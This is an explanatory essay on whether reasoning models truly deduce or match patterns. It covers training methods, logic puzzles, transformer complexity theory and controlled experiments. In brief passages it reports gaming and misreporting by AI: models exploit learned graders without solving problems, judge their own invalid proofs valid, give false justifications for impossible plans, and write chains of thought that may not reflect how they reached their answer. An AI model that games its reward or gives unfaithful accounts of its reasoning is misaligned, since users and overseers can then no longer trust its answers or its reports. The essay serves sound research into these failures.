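# Do reasoning models reason? Pattern matching and logical inference on unfamiliar problems

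## Reasoning models, deduction and matching by analogy

A reasoning model is a language model given further training to write out a long series of steps before it answers. The text between the question and the answer is called the chain of thought, or trace. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed in January 2025 with R1 and published an account of its training. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that reasoning models then won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. It also describes experiments in which reasoning models failed at tasks that look far easier.

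Researchers disagree about what lies behind such a record. Critics think the models match new problems to ones from their training and go wrong when the resemblance is misleading. Defenders think the models work problems out, making some mistakes, much as people do. The disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means. The Quanta essay uses the word to mean reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. In Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open reasoning models, defines it more loosely as drawing conclusions by generating inferences from observations. By Lambert's definition, a model that adapts a remembered solution to a new problem already reasons, which leaves little to dispute. By the stricter definition, the model's steps must also follow logically, which experiments can help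 test.

### How developers make a reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers cut a vast body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Most companies keep the details secret, but the Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of its Olmo 3 models, including the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a shorter run on 100 billion more that emphasised mathematics, code and question answering and already contained some thinking traces.

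A pretrained model can write out steps when prompted. Researchers found in 2022 that such prompting raised accuracy on arithmetic and symbolic problems. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the ideas that grew from that period as generating several attempts, evaluating them with an outside signal, and making the successful ones more probable.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given solutions. The developers used about 2.25 million examples for the larger Olmo 3 model. They collected prompts and took the reasoning traces largely from two existing models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, rather than from people. For programming problems, they kept only solutions that passed test cases. Further fine-tuning on traces from a third model, Qwen 3 32B, made Olmo 3 worse. The same traces improved it when the developers paired each with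 a poor one from a much smaller model and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the better of the two.

The last step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The model attempts a problem with a known answer, and a program gives the attempt a fixed reward $\alpha$ if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had the model make 16 attempts at each question and compared them with one another. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the "advantage"

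$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so.

The usual version of this training does not grade individual steps. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, every token of a response receives the same reward. A trace that makes two errors that cancel out and reaches the right answer receives the same reward as a flawless derivation. DeepSeek's team also rewarded format, but this only required the model to put its reasoning between the designated tags.

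The model also learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts fail, because every reward then equals the mean. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, conclude that the method depends on a base model that can already find a correct solution within a handful of guesses. Over a long training run, the model can start to solve questions it used to fail, because success on easier questions changes the model.

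The results were still large. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on traces. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer and began to include reconsidered steps and changes of approach, which DeepSeek's team took as a sign that the model had learned better reasoning strategies. That is plausible, because checking one's work does lead to more right answers, but the same reward would favour any writing habit that had this effect, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The released R1 went through more stages: training on a few thousand curated examples, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on a mixture that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts at about 800,000 samples, and a second round of reinforcement learning.

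How much each training stage contributes varies with the recipe. The smaller Olmo 3 model scored 57.6% on the 2025 AIME after supervised fine-tuning, 62.7% after the preference stage and 64.6% at the end of training. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, it scored 57.9%, 60.6% and 66.5%. The model had already reached most of its final score on both tests after learning to imitate other models' traces, though at least one of those models had learned to produce its traces through reinforcement learning.

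Some developers do grade the steps. DeepSeek's team avoided learned graders for R1's reasoning tasks because models tend to find ways to score well with them without solving the problem. Ten months later, a different DeepSeek group trained one to grade proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning", and report that models trained on final answers still often produce invalid proofs and then judge them valid. Their verifier was trained to give a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal error. But it could earn full reward by predicting the right score even if the faults it listed did not exist, so they trained a second model to check whether the faults were real. Outsiders do not know how far the leading commercial models of 2026 rely on this kind of grading.

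### Deduction, induction and analogy on one small island

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All whales are fish; all fish have scales; so all whales have scales" is valid but unsound. Deduction means drawing conclusions by valid steps, and a step is valid because of its form. Replacing "whales" with "bloops" and "fish" with "razzies" therefore leaves the argument valid.

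Induction goes from observed cases to a general claim, or to the next case. A thousand white swans support the claim that all swans are white but do not guarantee it. Analogy goes from one case to another, inferring that two cases alike in several respects are probably alike in a further one. Matching by analogy, as a way to answer problems, means adapting the solution of a similar problem without checking that it follows from the new premises. The fault is the missing check, since mathematicians also look for analogies all the time. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) accepts that a good hunch is valuable, provided that the solver can then establish from first principles that it is correct.

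Simple knights-and-knaves puzzles can separate deduction from matching by analogy. Everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A visitor meets two islanders, A and B, and A says, "We are both knaves."

If A is a knight, the statement is true, which makes A a knave. That is a contradiction, so A is a knave and the statement is false. A and B are therefore not both knaves, so B must be a knight.

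In a variant of the puzzle, A instead says, "At least one of us is a knave." If A were a knave, this would be a lie, so neither of them would be a knave, which is a contradiction. A is therefore a knight and the statement is true, so B must be the knave.

A reader can check the reasoning by going through all four possibilities. A possibility remains if A is a knight and the statement is true, or if A is a knave and the statement is false.

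| A | B | "We are both knaves" | Possible? | "At least one of us is a knave" | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | false | no | false | no |
| knight | knave | false | no | true | yes |
| knave | knight | false | yes | true | no |
| knave | knave | true | no | true | no |

The puzzles share their setting, their speaker and most of their words, but their answers are exact opposites. A solver who knows the first puzzle and relies on resemblance will write something like this for the second: "A knight could never call himself a knave, so A is lying. A is therefore a knave, and B is a knight." This reads like a proof, and its first clause is true, but in the second puzzle A claims only that one of the pair is a knave, which a knight can say whenever his companion is a knave. The solver would spot the mistake immediately by checking the answer against the statement. If A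 is a knave and B is a knight, the statement is true, but knaves do not make true statements.

Success on the second puzzle proves less than failure does, because the solver may have seen that puzzle too. Researchers have fine-tuned models on large sets of knights-and-knaves puzzles, and a model trained on both puzzles can match each to its answer.

People also reason by resemblance, and an argument's content affects whether they accept it. Many people accept the invalid argument "All nurses are employees; some employees work nights; so some nurses work nights" because its conclusion is true, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. The flaw is easy to see in an argument of the same form, "All nurses are employees; some employees are lumberjacks; so some nurses are lumberjacks". Kambhampati gives the example of the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may once have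 tested analytical thinking but now mostly shows who has studied lists of interview questions. Lambert admits to having reproduced half-remembered solution methods in exams to get partial credit, and he responds to the charge that AI systems only match patterns by saying that "humans are just pattern matching too".

That reply rebuts the argument that any trace of matching proves a system cannot reason, but it doesn't establish how well a given system copes when the pattern fails. IEEE Spectrum reported that Martha Lewis of the University of Amsterdam compared people and language models on tests of analogical reasoning. Both did well on the standard versions, but the models' scores fell much further than people's on new variants.

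### Three hypotheses about what the models do

According to the template hypothesis, a model retrieves a stored solution pattern and fills in the details of the new problem. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* defends a version of this view. The paper treats a language model as a fixed statistical mapping from the preceding text to probabilities for the next token, so that output which looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities. This description seems accurate, but it is weak support for the hypothesis, because a program that carried out a correct proof procedure and printed the result token by token would also be a mapping from preceding text to next token. Experiments provide better support. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a December 2025 talk, the Apple researchers Mirzadeh and Farajtabar point to controlled studies in which models fail badly after someone swaps the numbers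 in a problem or adds an irrelevant detail.

There is also an argument from principle that language models cannot perform strict deduction. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) takes it from the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who argue that the models lack experience of the world and so have no causal expectations against which to test a conclusion. This may hold for questions about physical or social life, but not for the island puzzles, whose text contains every rule a solver needs.

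According to the procedure hypothesis, training has given the model general methods, such as "assume one case and look for a contradiction", which it can apply to any premises, though it makes mistakes in carrying them out. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and he attributed earlier findings to the contrary to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Lambert takes a similar position, arguing that models break problems down and keep trying until they reach an answer, and that a list of individual failures cannot prove that they lack the ability to reason.

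Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in automated planning at Arizona State University, describes what language models do as approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns exactly what was stored in it, a language model rebuilds a probable continuation word by word from pieces of many sources. It can therefore produce text that no source contains, and it can also garble text it has seen thousands of times. In 2024 he used the term to deny that models without reasoning training reasoned at all. He and his colleagues later described the training of reasoning models as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". An outside checker separates good attempts from bad, and the updates make the model more likely to generate an attempt the checker would accept on its first try. Children who have worked out 7 × 8 often enough simply remember the answer, and on this account something similar happens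 in the models with whole stretches of argument. In 2026 Kambhampati placed the models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to matching.

Kempt and Lavie accept that the models imitate thinking out loud, test what they produce and revise it. They argue that doing this successfully is a form of reasoning, though a brittle one without understanding. Even if they are right, it still matters which of the three hypotheses is correct, because each gives a different prediction of when the models will fail.

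### What each hypothesis predicts

The first test is to rename the knights "florps" and the knaves "grelks" while keeping the rules the same. Under the procedure hypothesis, accuracy should barely change, because validity depends on form. Under the template hypothesis, it should collapse, at least if the model used the names to find the template. Approximate retrieval implies a partial loss of accuracy, which is smaller if the training data included many disguised versions of the problem.

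Kambhampati and colleagues ran this test on Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, with 600 problems in ordinary words and the same problems with the names of objects and actions disguised. GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, solved 35.5% of the plain problems and none of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 97.8% to 52.8%, and R1 from 97% to 42.6%. Pure template matching cannot easily explain how the reasoning models still solved about half of the disguised problems, but a model following a general procedure should not have failed on the rest. Some of the drop may come from the disguise itself, which uses ordinary words with distracting meanings, such as "feast", "craves" and "harmony", that a person would stumble over too. The two reasoning models also date from 2024 and early 2025 and were among the first of their kind.

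When a test reverses a puzzle's premise, for example so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, the kind of error a solver makes is more informative than the number of errors. A solver that carries out a procedure badly will make scattered mistakes, while one that relies on a template will repeatedly give the answer to the original puzzle. If models work by approximate retrieval, they should give the old answer mainly when the original is famous, because the stored text influences them most in those cases, and they should do better on reversed versions of obscure problems.

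The effect of lengthening a problem is harder to interpret than people on either side tend to allow. If each step of a procedure succeeds with probability $p$, the steps fail independently, and nothing catches the errors, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$, that is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 13% for 200. The procedure hypothesis therefore predicts a steep decline on long problems for an error-prone solver, though checking along the way would make the decline gentler. The template hypothesis implies a sudden drop at the limit of the lengths the training data covered. Approximate retrieval implies good performance up to some length, which increases with more training, and then a fall faster than $p^n$. A cap on output length can also produce a sudden drop. Lambert raised that objection to one well-known test by Apple researchers, in which the full solution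 was longer than the models could write.

Some problems combine familiar steps in a new way. A model that applies general procedures should solve them about as often as its success rates on the separate steps imply, whereas a model that relies on templates needs one for the whole problem. On Kambhampati's account, success should depend on how similar the combination is to those in the training data, which can be tested only by someone with access to that data.

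A final test is to give the model a problem that has no solution. Suppose an islander says, "I am a knave." A knight cannot say it, because it would be false, and a knave cannot say it, because it would be true. A solver that works through the cases finds that both fail and reports that no such islander exists, while a solver that matches returns the nearest stored answer, probably "A is a knave", with reasons. The early reasoning models behaved like matchers in this respect. When given unsolvable planning problems, they produced impossible plans and, in the words of Kambhampati and colleagues, "elaborate (and obviously false) justifications". This is weaker evidence of matching than it seems, because reinforcement learning usually draws on questions that have answers. A model could have a sound procedure and still have learned that "there is no solution" never earns a reward.

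Both hypotheses can be defended against contrary evidence. Someone who believes in templates can explain any success by assuming the model has more of them, and someone who believes in procedures can attribute any failure to a slip. These explanations are hard to rule out for commercial models, because nobody outside the company can inspect the training data. Open releases like Olmo 3 help because researchers can search the data for the supposed template. Error patterns also help, since giving the original answer to a puzzle that has been changed is hard to explain as a random slip.

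### The answer, the argument and the cause

Debates about reasoning models run together three different questions. Is the answer right? Is the written argument valid? Did that argument produce the answer?

Suppose a model gets the second island puzzle, the one about "at least one of us", and writes: "A admits that there is a knave among them, and only an honest person would admit that, so A is a knight and B is the knave." The answer is right, but the argument is invalid, because it would also make A a knight in the first puzzle, where A admits to even more and is a knave. A program that checked only the final answer would still give the model full marks. A model could also misread "at least one" as "both" and reach a wrong answer by valid reasoning. That failure would be evidence of a reading error, but not of an inability to deduce.

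Reading a model's chain of thought cannot establish whether the argument in it produced the answer. Researchers use the term faithfulness for the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the computation behind the answer, and they test for it by altering or removing steps to see whether the answer changes. An unfaithful chain of thought does not prove that the model was guessing, because the network may have followed a sound procedure that the text does not report.

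Much of the public argument uses evidence about one of these questions to support a claim about another. Lambert cites as evidence of reasoning that models use these structures to solve real tasks, but success on tasks shows only that the answers are right. When Quanta's writer asked whether OpenAI's proof of May 2026 had relied on methods outside the model's own chain of thought, Bubeck replied that the company had released the chain and anyone could look at it. OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, and even the original text would show only whether the argument was valid. Kambhampati's complaint that traces are "mumblings" concerns cause, and he does not dispute that the models solve hard problems. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute separates these questions. She told Quanta that the method works but that the text is not necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model.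 She still wants "the right answer for the right reason", because a user who cannot check an answer has to trust the process that led to it.

### Senses of "novel"

All sides agree that novel problems are the useful test of whether models reason, but they use "novel" in several senses. A problem can be new only in its numbers, as when a schoolbook question about 12 apples becomes one about 17. It can be new in its wording, like the puzzle about the island of florps and grelks. It can combine familiar steps in an unfamiliar order. It can have new rules, as when the island gains a third tribe whose members alternate between lying and telling the truth. It can also be a problem that nobody has solved.

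These are not ordered by difficulty. The island with three tribes may be unlike anything in the training data, yet a patient child could solve some of its puzzles. An open problem in mathematics is beyond most mathematicians, yet its solution may consist of known techniques that nobody had thought to combine. The training data certainly did not contain the answer to an open problem, but it may have contained the method or a similar one.

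A claim that the test problems were absent from training also doesn't settle in which sense they were new. The Olmo 3 team removed a training item when it contained at least half of the eight-token sequences in a test problem. This filter catches copies, but it would miss a problem with the same structure in different words, and a solver that had stored the structure would need only to fill in the new words.

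## Theory and small models trained from scratch

Researchers who train a small model from scratch know every example it has seen, so they can state exactly how a test problem differs from the training data. What the model learns depends partly on the limits of its architecture. Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and theorists have worked out which problems a transformer could solve with the best possible weights.

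### What a transformer can compute

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from earlier positions, an operation called attention, and processes the result. A long puzzle gets no more layers than a short one, which matters when each step depends on the last. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the input lists a thousand swaps of two cups. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time, but a transformer that must answer immediately has perhaps a few dozen layers to work out where the ball ends up.

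Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how far written steps remove this limit. Without them, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that fixed-depth circuits can solve if their gates can take majority votes. If some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory hold, TC⁰ excludes both the cups task for lists of unlimited length and the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. A chain of thought that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little. One that grows in proportion to the input makes the cups task solvable, because the model can write down where the ball is after each swap. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can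 solve in polynomial time.

For an input of length $n$ and a chain of $t(n)$ tokens, the general result is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2).$$

The left side means that if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve a problem in $t(n)$ steps, some transformer can solve it by writing $t(n)$ tokens. The right side means that a Turing machine needs at most roughly $t(n)^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, to solve any problem a transformer can solve with $t(n)$ tokens.

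The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, which moves along a tape, reading and writing one cell at a time. Each token in the chain records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read the current cell, the transformer must look up the last token written there. This is awkward because attention averages past moves instead of adding them, so cell 3 appears as 3/10 at the tenth position and 3/20 at the twentieth. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing each average with 1 over the position number and scaling the pair to a fixed length. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) point in the same direction, so scaling makes them identical and attention can match them.

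The construction assumes an idealised form of attention, numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text, and a small change to how the network normalises its values. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, and says that a chain of unlimited length lets a transformer simulate any Turing machine. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a finding that written steps let a model with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

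The problems in P include chaining rules of the form "if A and B, then C", which is a basic kind of deduction. Transformers that write out their steps can therefore carry out at least this kind of deduction in principle. But the theorem only establishes that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them.

### Weights that exist but that training does not find

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found a case where they could check both halves of this. Their SimpleLogic problems give some facts about Alice, such as that she is smart, and some rules, such as that she is evil if she is smart. The model has to decide whether these imply that another adjective describes her. The adjectives' meanings are irrelevant, and no problem needs a chain of more than six rules.

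They used BERT, a language model from 2018, which answered yes or no without writing out intermediate steps. They first set its weights by hand. The first layer parsed the text, and each later layer applied every rule whose conditions the model had already established. This version solved every problem, and because it had more layers than those problems required, it could also handle chains of up to ten rules.

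They then trained an ordinary BERT on examples generated in two ways. The rule-first method draws facts and rules at random and computes what follows from them. The label-first method sets which adjectives are true and then generates facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, so a model that had learned to chain rules should do equally well on both kinds of problem. But a model trained on rule-first problems scored 95.5% on new rule-first problems of depth six and 57.3% on label-first ones. A model trained on label-first problems dropped to 53.0% on rule-first problems of depth two. A model trained on both kinds scored 95.6% on the mixture at depth six, but only 55.2% on a slightly altered label-first set with more alternative proofs.

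The models had learned to use statistical clues. Adding rules to a problem can add conclusions but not remove any, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "yes", as did 92.7% of the rule-first problems with 80 rules. Other clues include the number of facts and the average length of the rules, and a model that combines several clues can guess correctly almost every time on some groups of problems. When Zhang and colleagues resampled the training data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, accuracy on label-first problems of depth six rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. Removing all the clues is not feasible, because they follow from logic and the number of examples needed to balance them grew roughly exponentially with the number of clues.

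Lack of capacity cannot explain the failure, since the same network with different weights made no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trained model "has not learned to reason". That may be too strong for the model trained on rule-first problems, which scored above 99% on label-first problems up to depth two and 96.0% at depth three. It may have chained rules correctly for a few steps and relied on clues for the rest. That explanation does not fit the model trained on label-first problems, whose accuracy on rule-first problems was already down to 66.9% at depth one. BERT is also very different from a reasoning model, since it is small and old and had to answer without writing anything down.

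Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, did train a model on written steps. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3, a pretrained model much larger than BERT, on multiplication, logic-grid puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. For multiplication they used about 1.8 million examples with factors of up to four digits. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. It still failed on these when the training examples included every intermediate step, and when training continued long after accuracy had levelled off. This extended training cost $50,000 without the steps and $40,000 with them.

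Dziri and colleagues found that models often got the first and last digits right in products that were otherwise wrong. They had predicted that models would pick up shortcuts such as working out the last digit of a product from only the last digits of its factors. In 37 × 48 = 1,776, for example, the final 6 comes from 7 × 8 = 56. The researchers concluded that the models match fragments of a calculation to fragments seen in training, which is the template hypothesis applied to parts of a problem.

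Dziri and colleagues also argued that generating text one token at a time is a fundamental obstacle, even when a model writes out its steps. The theory does not support this, because long multiplication takes only polynomially many steps, so suitable weights exist. They did show that GPT-3 did not learn a general method by imitating worked solutions to small problems. Their models date from before 2024, and none had gone through the reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model.

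### Rotating and shifting letters

The people testing GPT-3 still did not know what was in its pretraining data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models from random weights on an artificial task. Their set-up, DataAlchemy, uses the 26 letters of the alphabet and two operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later, going back to A after Z, so A becomes N and P becomes C. "Shift" moves the first letter of a string to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem gives a string and two operations to carry out in order, and the model writes the intermediate string and then the answer.

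The team at Arizona State University tested the models under four conditions. A response counted as an exact match only if both the intermediate string and the answer were right.

| Condition | Example of training problems | Example of test problems | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same operations | rotate–rotate | rotate–rotate | 100% |
| New combination | rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 0.01% |
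| One new operation | rotate–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% |
| Only new operations | rotate–rotate | shift–shift | 0% |

The two scores of 0% are weak evidence that the models can't reason. A model trained only on rotate–rotate has no examples of a shift and no knowledge of English to help it guess what the shift symbol means, so no solver in its position could do better, however well it reasoned.

The score on new combinations matters most. The model had practised shifting as both the first and the second operation, and now only had to shift twice in a row. It always wrote the correct intermediate string but almost always gave the wrong answer. Given APPLE, a model that makes this mistake correctly writes PPLEA, but then rotates it to CCYRN instead of shifting again to get PLEAP. Zhao and colleagues explain the error as copying the most similar sequence from training. They print a real example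 from a related test, in which a model trained only on rotate–shift had to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC but then shifted it to HFCU, although a second rotation would have restored HUSP.

Even the 0.01% may be luck, because rotating and shifting give the same result for a few strings. Both turn ANAN into NANA, for example. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 26 (0.006%) have this property, which is enough to account for the score if the test used four-letter strings, as the paper's examples do.

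In the training data for this condition, whenever the first operation was a shift, the second was a rotation. The rules "carry out the second operation named" and "after a shift, always rotate" therefore fitted every training example equally well, and the model learned the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in BERT. The error also suggests that the result depends on having only two operations, since with twenty operations in varied combinations, a shortcut like this would fail on most of the training examples.

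Some models made the opposite mistake and reached right answers by wrong steps. The two operations give the same result in either order:

| Order | Intermediate string | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| APPLE: rotate, then shift | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| APPLE: shift, then rotate | PPLEA | CCYRN |

When the researchers trained a model only on rotate–shift and asked it for shift–rotate, its final answers were all right but its intermediate strings were all wrong. It followed the order from training instead of the one in the question, writing NCCYR where it should have written PPLEA.

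Zhao and colleagues checked this explanation with a third operation, which reverses the string. The order now matters, since shifting APPLE and then reversing it gives AELPP, while reversing and then shifting it gives LPPAE. A model trained on one order and tested on the other got 0% of its intermediate strings and answers right. New combinations of shifting and reversing fared only slightly better than before, with exact-match scores of 6.66% for shifting twice and 9.19% for reversing twice.

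Changes in length hurt performance just as much. A model trained only on four-letter strings got no exact matches on strings of two, three, five or six letters. When the task was to rotate and then shift IGLLQ, one model output TYYV, shortening the correct answer, TYYDV, to four letters. Models trained only on problems with two operations also failed on problems with one. When the task was to rotate AABD once, one of them padded its working with extra letters and then output AABD, which is the result of rotating twice. Some of this rigidity comes from the training format. When the researchers packed several strings together, which exposed the model to a wider range of lengths, it performed better on lengths it had not been trained on.

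In the format tests, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of altered symbols grew, and insertions reduced it the most. These tests are the hardest to interpret because some changes leave the question without a clear answer. The inserted symbols had not appeared in training, and the rules don't define how to rotate them.

The models recovered quickly with fine-tuning. About 0.015% of the data for an unseen combination was enough for them to generalise to the rest. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly enlarges the region the model can handle. The result can also be read more favourably. If the data consists of all four-letter strings, 0.015% is about 70 examples, far too few to serve as a lookup table for more than 450,000 strings, so the fine-tuned model must have been applying something general. Recovery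 was weaker for unfamiliar arrangements of letters, where fine-tuning helped only if its examples closely resembled the test strings.

### A bound on error that does not predict failure

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of their view that a chain of thought works only near the training data. Suppose a loss function scores each response from 0 for a perfect one to $B$ for the worst possible. Let $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ be the average loss on $n$ training examples and $R_{\text{test}}$ the expected loss on test problems. With probability at least $1-\delta$, according to the theorem,

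$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, so that $B = 1$. Suppose also that the model makes no mistakes on its training set, and that the set is so large that the last term is negligible. At $\Delta = 0.1$, the theorem limits the error rate on test problems to 20%. At $\Delta = 0.5$ the limit is 100%, which every model satisfies, and at $\Delta = 1$ it is 200%. In the test where a model trained on rotate–rotate had to do shift–shift, the two sets of questions do not overlap, so $\Delta = 1$ and the theorem gives no information about the model's error rate. A more careful proof would remove the factor of 2, but the limit at $\Delta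 = 1$ would still be 100%.

More importantly, the theorem gives an upper bound on error. It limits how badly a model can do near its training data but doesn't show that a model must do badly far from it. A short program that rotates and shifts letters correctly has zero error at every value of $\Delta$, which is consistent with the theorem. The distance also doesn't measure differences in logic. For example, renaming the island's knights and knaves would put $\Delta$ at 1 without changing which arguments are valid.

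The last term has a separate problem because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a model chosen before the examples are drawn, whereas training chooses the model to fit them. A model that had memorised its $n$ examples would have no training error and could still fail on every new problem from the same distribution. The paper's appendix contains a theorem that the chance of success shrinks exponentially as a problem becomes less familiar. But its proof assumes that each unfamiliar element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1, which is the point in dispute. The paper's evidence therefore comes from its experiments.

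### Whether the result carries over to pretrained models

An obvious objection is that training on only two operations would not lead a model to develop general methods, whereas a pretrained model has seen text about ciphers, lists and instructions, and examples of many two-step procedures. To address this, Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests with models trained from scratch at sizes from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Meta's Llama3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on DataAlchemy problems.

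| Test | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same operations | 100% | 100% |
| New combination | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One new operation, or only new ones | 0% | 0% |
| One operation, after training on two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations, after training on two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% of symbols altered | 32.30% | 9.96% |

The numbers make this reply look stronger than it is. The fine-tuning lasted 24,000 steps with 128 examples in each, or about 3 million examples of a single narrow task. Training like this can make a model produce one fixed pattern whatever the question. The score of 0% on problems with a single operation points to this, since carrying out two operations in a row requires carrying out one. The experiment shows that heavy fine-tuning on a template produces a model that follows the template, and that pretraining does not prevent this. It does not show how Qwen3-14B would have done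 if the researchers had explained the two operations in plain English and let it write a chain of thought of any length.

The training method matters too. All the DataAlchemy models learned by imitating given solutions, while other researchers have used reinforcement learning to teach models to combine operations. Both pretrained models are also small by 2026 standards.

To illustrate the problem in a commercial model, the team asked Google's Gemini whether the United States was founded in a leap year, according to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*. Gemini correctly reasoned that 1776 was a leap year because it is divisible by 4 and is not a century year, but then concluded that the country was founded in a normal year. The researchers call such output "fluent nonsense". When the article's writer put the question to newer models, GPT-5-Thinking and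 Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it correctly, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash got it wrong. One question is not much evidence in either direction, but the contradiction is evidently not a permanent feature of language models.

### Four puzzles at larger sizes

Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (June 2026) got a more mixed result in another controlled experiment, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*. They built RecurrReason, a set of 10,817 puzzles of four types, each with a shortest solution found by exhaustive search. Block World is a version of the block-stacking task Blocksworld. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a pile of disks between pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, the solver must swap two rows of pieces that can only move forward. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and an actor may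 be with someone else's agent only if their own agent is there too.

The researchers trained two small models, T5-small (60 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million), on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. The models had to predict the next position from the current one and the goal, then continue from their own predictions. A puzzle counted as solved if every move was legal and the model reached the goal in at most twice the minimum number of moves.

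| Puzzle | Best score, new puzzles of sizes 1–7 | Best score, sizes 8–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Block World | 97.27% | 81.00% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 11.11% | 0% |
| Checkers Jumping | 1.11% | 0.10% |
| River Crossing | 0% | 0% |

The T5 that scored 81% on Block World had been pretrained on web text before the researchers fine-tuned it. Its accuracy fell from 84% at sizes 8 and 9 to 75% at size 10. Mannem and colleagues take this gradual decline as a sign that the model had learned a rule and was not recalling solutions. That seems reasonable, and the decline contrasts with the sudden collapse in DataAlchemy.

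However, the larger Block World puzzles did not require more moves. The shortest solutions averaged 9.1 moves at size 7 and 8.4 at size 10, so the paper's explanation that errors accumulate over more moves cannot account for the falling scores here. Instead, each move became harder to get right as the board became more crowded. If errors on different moves are independent, an accuracy of at least 93% at size 7 implies an error rate of at most 0.8% per move, and 75% at size 10 implies about 3.4%.

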